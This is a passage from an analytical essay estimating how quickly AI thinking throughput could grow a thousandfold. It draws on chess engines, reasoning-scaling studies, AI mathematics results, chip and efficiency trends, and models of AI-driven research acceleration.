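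The historical line also mixes faster computers with better programs. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) includes a series that isolates the effect of better programs. A tester plays each new version of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, 20,000 times against one fixed older version, on one machine with the same time limit. Stockfish gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026, enough to score 98 percent against the 2013 version with no extra computation. At 50 points per doubling, a fixed program would have needed roughly 10,000 times the search speed to gain as much.

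In chess, a good method can make up for a large disadvantage in speed. Yudkowsky notes that Garry Kasparov could compete with IBM's Deep Blue while considering perhaps two moves a second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second (Yudkowsky's figure of two billion is ten times too high). A later program, Rybka, was far stronger than Kasparov on a computer that performed only 2.8 billion operations a second, so Kasparov's method was also far from the best possible.

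Michael Vassar pointed out in the 2008 debate that people gain chess rank steadily with study while programs need exponentially more search, a contrast he found bizarre. But extra search doesn't change a program the way study changes a player. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used its computation for something much more like study. It learned chess by playing against itself, then beat Stockfish while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second, though each position took far more computation. Vassar's remark was informal, and strong players eventually stop improving, so we can't infer from it what a thousand times as much study would do.

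### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Researchers can keep a language model fixed and measure how much better it performs with more thinking. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) did this for competitive programming. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the model's reasoning.

At about 100,000 tokens per answer, the researchers reached what they call a compute wall, where a single training step took four hours on 256 processors. Accuracy was still rising at that point, so the limit was the amount of computation required. A model normally compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the computation this takes grows as the square of the length. If these comparisons make up most of the computation, a thousand times as much allows a chain of reasoning only 32 times as long, which is five doublings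 instead of ten. The researchers then raised the total number of tokens more than tenfold by running many shorter threads side by side, each of which checked and revised its own work.

Longer reasoning can also do harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models with a wide range of token budgets and found that each increase added less benefit as the budget grew, although 8,000 tokens cost 16 times as much as 500. It also found that models sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one when they kept reasoning.

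*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an experiment that forced a model to keep thinking. Whenever the model was about to stop, the researchers blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait". They did this up to six times per question and reported that the improvement extrapolated "to some extent". They also had a model answer the same question up to 64 times in parallel and took the majority answer.

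The accuracy of majority voting has to level off, because with enough attempts the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, another thousand attempts only make the wrong result more certain.

Repeated attempts do much better when something can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

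1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 percent |
| None | None |

A thousandfold gain can look like a new ability. A model that solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries seems unable to solve it until someone runs it a thousand times and checks the results. The model still won't solve problems on which its chance of success is practically zero. This is roughly Vinge's point about the fast dog, except that nobody can tell from a few failures whether the chance of success is one in a thousand or zero.

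Using computation more selectively can reduce how much is needed. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) ranks a model's attempts by a measure of how much internal processing went into their tokens, and keeps the most promising. On competition mathematics and science questions, this matched or beat majority voting with about half the computation, and the first 50 tokens of an attempt were enough to judge it. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that when a system makes the same number of attempts at every question, to get the best overall score, it makes far more than it needs to on many of them.

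The amounts of computation compared in these voting and overthinking tests differ by factors of 16 to 64. If accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of computation, a thousandfold gain would raise it less than twice as much as a 64-fold gain, because 64-fold is six doublings and a thousandfold is about ten.

### More code, but few more releases

Fixed tests measure a model by itself, but most AI systems work within a longer process that includes people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, which avoided comparing adopters with people who might have been using AI privately at the same time.

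The study covered three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows how much activity rose after a developer adopted all three.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
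| Proposed changes sent for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still had to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which means one is a poor replacement for the other.

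Suppose a stage of production follows their kind of formula, and AI output and human effort start out equally important. With human effort fixed, doubling AI output would raise the result of that stage by 21 percent, and multiplying AI output by a thousand would raise it by 26 percent. The first doubling would therefore provide about four-fifths of the benefit of a thousandfold gain.

The gap widened after release. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The new apps may have been poor, or people may have been slow to find them.

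These results are better evidence about people who use AI tools than about a mind that could do the whole job. The study couldn't measure software quality directly, and it left out programs that companies write for their own use. AI agents could also take over reviewing. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* argues that as tools get faster, the time a job takes shrinks towards the human's share of it, which gives employers more reason to replace the human. The estimated elasticity describes how people and AI worked together from 2022 to 2026, and it could change as AI takes over more stages.

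### A thousand times as many scientists

Science has already had something like a thousandfold gain in throughput, because the number of scientists has grown so much. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimates from four lists of significant advances that output per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists rose by about the same factor, which would mean total output hardly changed.

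If that were right, adding minds would be nearly useless. But a list of great discoveries tends to include only so many per generation, however much scientists find out. The same reader argues that researchers in a field have limited attention, so most papers go almost unread. Another reader, who works on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, says the easy experiments in that field ran out quickly. He also doubts that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, and that objection seems decisive against the idea that extra scientists add nothing.

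Yudkowsky agrees that science benefits surprisingly little from extra people, and thinks an extra decade would help much more. He mostly blames human institutions, in which every scientist needs years of schooling and must compete for the attention of a few leaders. AI copies could avoid much of this but would still face the shortage of easy discoveries. The historical record doesn't show how much of the poor return came from each cause.

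### Did mathematics move first?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that only thinking speed held back theoretical mathematics, while particle physics and parts of astronomy had to wait for accelerators and space telescopes. If he was right, a large increase in machine thinking should affect mathematics first.

In 2026, a gain in throughput quickly changed what AI could do in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the year's results. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, Levent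 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Progress in mathematics had been much slower. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to Erdős's questions went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had settled some of them years earlier.

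Results outside mathematics fit Yudkowsky's division less well. By August 2026, METR had found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software security flaws. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 flaws in the first seven months of the year, compared with six in all of 2025. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of how well people optimise algorithms. These included the rating of the chess program Stockfish and a contest to train a small image-recognition program, where a run lasts about two seconds, so entrants don't have to wait long for results.

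METR's possible explanations are that people spent less on optimisation, that language models are worse at it, or that companies are keeping their discoveries secret. Secrecy is probably part of the explanation, since data that OpenAI published in November showed its own base models improving much faster from early 2026.

Mathematics and the search for security flaws both need little equipment, but they also produce results that can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run an attack to see whether it works. Philosophy would help to show which feature matters more, because it needs no instruments but has no reliable way to check an answer. It should speed up as much as mathematics if thinking is all that matters, but lag far behind if checking matters more.

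The experimental half of Yudkowsky's division is harder to test. METR notes that no single number measures the work of most scientists, so there is no comparable count for physics or biology. The 2026 results support his view of mathematics, but they don't yet show how much instruments will slow the experimental sciences.

### More throughput or better models?

The best evidence that better models mattered more than quantity of thought is the ten open problems that OpenAI's model Astra solved by August. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its commercial rates. That is about $200 a problem, which many people could have spent on an older model, so a lack of computation can't have kept these problems open.

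The figure presumably leaves out failures. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guesses that Astra succeeded on at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures OpenAI tried. If a failure cost as much as a success, the whole search cost between $40,000 and $200,000, which is still little for a large company.

Navier–Stokes took far more computing. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that around 10,000 agents worked on it. OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says they found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started and wrote some 130 billion tokens on that problem. A person talking without a break at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 working years to say that much. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the computing cost millions of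 dollars, around 10,000 times the average for the ten earlier problems.

Enormous throughput may well have turned failure into success here, but the model had also changed. According to the Understanding AI comment, OpenAI had already tried the Millennium problems without success when it announced the ten results. The company says it began the September effort partly because of a "step change in performance of our internal model". The AI also used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed, according to Scientific American. To separate these causes, someone would have to give the older model the same 130 billion tokens and the same literature. In the same run, OpenAI's agents also tried the other open Millennium problems and solved none, so the extra throughput was not enough to solve every problem.

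The Riemann proof shows a different division of labour. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The quantity of thinking did matter for writing the proof down, because it runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. One person writing fifty lines a working day would need over 1,300 years to finish it.

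Better models seem to explain most of why these problems became solvable in 2026. High throughput explains more of why so many were solved so quickly, and it may have been essential for the hardest. Better models come partly from more computation, because training uses computation to change what a model knows. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a fixed mind gains from thinking more, but much stronger evidence of how much a mind gains when it also learns.

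Williams cautions that the kind of intelligence needed to prove theorems may not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Learning needs feedback

If most of the benefit comes from learning, the speed of learning matters as much as the speed of thought. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human experts. Experts do well mainly because practice has given them good mental representations, which guide what they notice, expect and try. A beginner may think for much longer and still do worse.

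Practice builds these representations only if people find out how well they did. Weather forecasters become expert because they make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn the result. Intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never find out whether they were right. A mind that ran a thousand times faster could get a thousand times as much useful practice at chess, where the next game can start at once. But it would get no more practice at forecasting the next day's weather, because it would still have to wait a day for each result.

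Some things are also hard to predict however well a mind learns. In weather forecasts, small measurement errors grow over time. If they doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a forecast by only ten days, and more thinking about the old measurements might not extend it at all.

Sotala accepts such limits but doubts that people are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. In the first year, their average error score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores zero. By the end of the second year, their average error was 0.07. Most of them weren't specialists in the subjects they were predicting, so there was evidently a lot of room to improve through better methods, though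 this doesn't show whether there is as much room above the best amateurs.

### Can a human mind already think anything?

Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) suggests a reason to expect no change in kind. As Yudkowsky describes it, the characters know of a "General Intelligence Theorem", under which any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. People in this future run on fast computers, but there are no superintelligences because no higher level of intelligence exists. A thousandfold gain in throughput would make such minds faster without expanding what they could think about.

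The idea resembles the well-established result that a universal computer can run any program any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and endless paper can follow the same instructions, so in principle a person can compute anything a superintelligence can.

Yudkowsky answers that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, and some probably never could. If one of them were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person doing the simulation still wouldn't. Yudkowsky adds that even an immortal mouse would pass this test of universality, so passing it can't be what makes human minds special.

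The time involved strengthens his answer. He uses a crude estimate that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, a person doing one operation a second would need over 300 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. A thousandfold speedup would cut that to a little over 300,000 years. So even if universality is true in principle, it makes no practical difference to a mind only a thousand times faster.

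Every competent chess player can consider every legal move, yet the best players reliably beat the rest. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a fable that Yudkowsky published in 2025, is about a Mr. Humman who doesn't accept that such levels of ability exist. He thinks he could hold his own against an International Master, a title that requires a rating of at least 2400, and insists that no simple number can sum up a player like him. A listener points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 to have even 40–60 odds. The fable exposes a gap in Egan's idea, because a mind that can represent every thought may still be very bad at finding the right one, but it proves nothing about intelligence in general.

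A more modest version of the idea, which is harder to dismiss, is that human-level understanding may be enough for every technology that matters, so more general minds would gain little. Yudkowsky grants that every future technology people can now imagine seems to be within human understanding, but he replies that this is weak evidence. One reason to agree is that people could hardly have imagined technologies beyond their understanding.

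The Riemann proof may be a small test of whether more throughput leads to a difference in kind. Lean confirms that the proof is correct, but mathematicians expect to spend months working out why. If they can extract a few ideas that a good student could follow, the result will look like ordinary mathematics done sooner. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Other mathematicians are still checking it, and if it is correct, one person was able to prove the theorem without AI. A true result whose proof no person could ever understand would be better evidence of a difference in kind.

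Yudkowsky's answer to Egan also implies a limit on what speed can do. If someone can't learn linear algebra because their brain can't form the right representations, a thousand more years with the same brain may not help. Extra time would help only if they could use it to find a new way to learn or to change their brain.

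## How fast AI systems are gaining throughput

Even if a thousandfold gain in throughput would transform what a mind can do, it would cause a hard takeoff only if it came within months. People can at least partly measure how fast throughput is growing. Chips and efficiency determine how much thinking AI systems can do in total, and the speed at which one model produces output determines how much of that total a single mind can use.

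### More chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The total computing power of all the chips sold so far grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, while their capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6, largely because newer chips suit that work better. An agent has to keep fetching the model's weights and the record of its own earlier steps from memory, so a chip with very fast arithmetic may still spend much of its time waiting for data.

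Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. A longer series of its data shows total computing power growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the supply of chips has, if anything, grown more slowly recently.

One company's computing can grow faster than the world's if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending quadruples each year. At that pace, it would rise a thousandfold in five years. But Anthropic would then be spending about $40 trillion a year, roughly a third of what the world now produces annually, so spending alone can't supply a thousandfold gain in throughput.

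### Less computation per thought

Efficiency is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually estimate how much models have improved, subtract what the extra computation should have contributed, and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or 2.8-fold progress a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. A study of what companies charge for open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, gave about threefold.

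Other estimates range more widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from about three times a year for pretraining alone to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. It also reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out at about 2.55 times a year. The comparison uses loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text.

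Most of these figures describe training, but throughput depends on how much computation a model takes to run. The two are related, because a smaller model with the same ability takes less computation both to train and to run. They can also move in opposite directions. If a company trains a model to reason at ten times the length, it may get more ability from the same training budget, but each answer takes ten times the computation. Of the three estimates, the one based on prices is the most closely tied to running a model, so threefold a year seems the most reasonable figure to use for throughput.

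### Which rates multiply?

Throughput is computing power divided by the computation per thought, so the growth rates for chips and running efficiency multiply. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain takes at each rate, if it stays constant.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of installed chips | 2.6 times | 7.2 years |
| Their capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | 4.5 years |
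| Efficiency, from the GPT-2 figure | 2.55 times | 7.4 years |
| Efficiency, common estimate | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| Efficiency, highest estimate | 10 times | 3 years |
| Computing power and threefold efficiency | 7.8 times | 3.4 years |
| Agent capacity and threefold efficiency | 13.8 times | 2.6 years |

The last row may count some gains twice. The price study adjusted for cheaper hardware, but if that adjustment left out part of newer chips' advantage in running agents, that part appears in both numbers. Multiplying agent capacity by the tenfold estimate would give 1.8 years but would mix the cost of running models with the cost of building them. Growth in a company's spending can't be multiplied by growth in its chips either, because the spending pays for the chips.

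At present rates, the amount of thinking the world's AI chips can do at a fixed level of ability grows a thousandfold in about three years. This is very fast by the standards of any other industry, but still a soft takeoff by the usual definition.

These figures also overstate how quickly the world has become able to run more copies of the newest model, because developers have used much of their gain for bigger models and longer reasoning.

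### A fleet and a single mind

All these rates describe a fleet of models, which can be much faster than any one of its members. For example, the 10,000 or so agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem together wrote around 410,000 tokens a second, over 100,000 times as fast as a person talks. Divided among the 10,000 agents, that is about 41 tokens a second each, only twelve times as fast as a person talks. The agents probably wrote faster than this average while they were writing, since some would have been waiting for tools or would have started late. Talking is also a crude stand-in for thinking.

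Measures of AI hardware often hold the speed of each agent fixed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, measures how many coding agents a set of chips can run at once per megawatt, with each agent meeting a target output speed. A system that scores twice as high can run twice as many agents on the same power, without any agent necessarily running faster.

Adding agents is easier than making each one faster, partly for an economic reason. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips read the model's weights from memory. One read can serve many agents, so a company gets the most total output by running them in large batches at a modest speed. Smaller batches make each agent faster, but the same chips then produce less output overall.

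Public figures for the growth of a single model's output speed are scarce, so any estimate depends on an assumed growth rate. If speed doubled every year, a thousandfold gain would take ten years. If it grew 20 percent a year, the gain would take 38. If efficiency improved threefold a year and every gain went into making a model of fixed ability faster, it would take 6.3 years, which is probably the most favourable case. Companies haven't used their efficiency gains that way. Current trends therefore give much less support to claims about a single mind doing a thousand times as much thinking than to claims about an industry doing so.

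### Is the feedback strong enough?

A thousandfold gain in throughput would take a few years if the rates of improvement stayed constant. It could happen within months only if those rates rose, most plausibly because AI did more of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training computation stay the same. Their condition for efficiency to accelerate is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

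return to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one scale. For the third number, they use data on how ECI scores rise with training computation, and assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computation. An increase of about 15 percent in either computation or algorithmic efficiency then adds one ECI point. For the first number, they assume that efficiency and total research effort have both tripled each year, so a lab has needed about 15 percent more effort each time efficiency rose by 15 percent to keep progress at the same pace.

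A 15 percent rise in efficiency produces a model one point better, and keeping up the pace then takes 15 percent more research effort. To reach the threshold where the loop sustains itself, the better model must therefore make research 15 percent more productive. Otherwise, more people or chips have to make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain in a model's score has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. The researchers assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent a point.

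The table shows how much the result depends on that fourfold figure. The two lower gains come from a METR survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and the highest is the gain needed to reach the threshold.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Share of the needed extra effort that AI supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 percent | 14 percent |
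| 2 times | 4 percent | 28 percent |
| 4 times | 9 percent | 56 percent |
| 11.7 times | 15 percent | 100 percent |

Feedback can still speed up progress substantially when it falls short of the threshold. If AI supplies 56 percent of the extra effort and the other inputs keep growing as before, then under the same model progress eventually settles at 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times its pace without AI's help. At that pace, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take 2.7 years instead of 6.3.

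### How firm is the 9 percent?

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff were estimating their own productivity, and research also needs computation for experiments, so doubling each person's output less than doubles the research. METR (2026) had earlier judged a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report to be weak evidence because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. The calculation also takes the productivity figure from a survey published with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the ECI score from a different model.

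Those problems mostly suggest that the true figure is below 9 percent, but others suggest that it is higher. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the effect has almost certainly been growing. As Cunningham and colleagues say, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The highest estimate is that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort tripled, each unit of effort has produced about twice as much improvement. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent, and the same 9 percent is enough to pass it. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies don't publish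 what they spend on each input, and there is little reliable public data on training computation after 2024. I take the result as evidence that the loop is within a factor of two or three of sustaining itself, but I have no confidence about which side it is on by now.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also gives reasons why an acceleration might be brief. AI will probably help with some parts of model-building much more than others. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its possible efficiency, research can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on the parts where AI helps less.

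METR found something like this in NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. An agent's first improvements cost less, but its progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run reached a few thousand dollars. Giving the same agent a thousand times the budget would probably have added little.

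In August 2025, before these data were available, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 percent chance that effective computation (training computation multiplied by efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

### What the laboratories report

Of all the figures, the laboratories' use of AI for their own research is growing fastest. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what customers would pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, which is the speed of a hard takeoff.

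This growth can't last, because most of it comes from moving existing chips to a new use. A share of computing that grows a hundredfold in six months must have started at 1 percent or less, and it can't grow a hundredfold again once it is above 1 percent. Still, the growth shows that one kind of throughput, the amount of machine thinking aimed at AI research, can briefly rise far faster than the supply of chips.

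OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. For example, its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day, but Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure counts how long the agents run, whether or not they achieve anything.

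Success rates are more informative. In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A company would look to improve inference code to reduce the computation each thought takes, so the agents were weakest at work that directly affects throughput. The researchers who used the agents most were each using $23,000 of agent computing a day.

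Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between activity and progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times the code still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement on research decisions, and Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 its choices beat human researchers' choices 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the models of 2025. Anthropic estimates that by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

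METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside check based on internal evidence, but the public can see only part of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so even people with access to the best data are quite unsure how to read it.

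### The fall in pretraining loss

If AI is speeding up research, the effect should eventually appear in the models. The most striking sign that it has is that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has started to fall about seven times as fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company had tested on a fixed set of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

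Loss usually falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of effective computation, at least over a limited range, so a sevenfold faster fall doesn't mean that throughput is growing seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective computation had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow ten-million-fold a year for loss to fall seven times as fast. Nothing in the data on chips or efficiency comes near that. Either the earlier pace was unusually slow, or something else about the training changed.

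A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the earlier pace was slow. gw says OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with far more chips than its last successful run had used. This explanation fits the timing of the break well but fits its size less well, since two years at the old rate comes to 0.044 and half a year at the new rate comes to 0.078. The bigger training runs could account for the difference. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should continue if AI-assisted research is the cause. Another year of data would help to tell these explanations apart.

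Other measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's hypothesis about why. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token, but models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens in a row, so a model can get much better at prediction without improving as much at long tasks. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write working code.

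When capability indexes do show a speedup, its cause is also disputed. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared, in 2024, while the fourth stayed on a straight line. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a LessWrong user of that name opened in 2024, compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and many people credited coding agents. But each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reasoning training later. I find this argument quite persuasive about 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about 2026, when the agents were far better.

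### Can research labour replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, between labour and experimental computation determines how much a shortage of experiments would hold back AI researchers. When *σ* is above 1, more of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, however much of the other is added.

If labour and chips start out equally important, and a company gets a thousand times the labour but no more chips, the result of the standard formula depends heavily on *σ*.

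| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort from 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond by using much more computation per researcher, computation and researchers are probably good substitutes.

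The estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which would readily allow a software-driven explosion. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more computation, so a company can buy more chips every year and still run no more of the experiments that matter. This model gave a *σ* of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

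So the same 27 observations support both the top and bottom rows of the table, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. Their first model has better data behind it, but adding the size of the training runs to the equation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that model were correct.

Another problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. It also puts training computation on both sides of the fitted equation, which may have left little variation for the relative prices to explain. The one-third ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and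 colleagues puts the ratio that year at about nine, with 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently.

An experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory give its teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and computation and compare their progress, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could do with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

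Some evidence also supports the worry that many advances pay off only at a larger scale. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining efficiency had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and 1.5 a year for small ones. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because they expected more chips every year, and they might find different methods if they didn't expect more.

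### How short can the cycles get?

According to gw, the largest training runs last three to four months by outside estimates, and OpenAI seems to have taken five or six months between two major models in 2026.

A company can shorten its training runs by giving up some of the improvement in its models. If chips and training efficiency keep growing at recent rates, a year from now it could repeat today's three-month run in about twelve days. Adding chips will not shorten a run indefinitely, because each step of training starts from the weights the previous step produced.

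The minimum time to add chips is much longer. An advanced chip typically spends around three months in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Shortages can also move from one part to another. Epoch AI found that production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, rather than by the processors. Output can jump when a supplier is ready for it. For example, the computing power of Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled in a single quarter of 2026, mostly because Broadcom shipped more chips and partly because each chip was more powerful.

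Money and politics may slow this down further. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out would require "dramatic economic changes". Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Demand is also rising, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that compute for agents' long-running work will soon run short.

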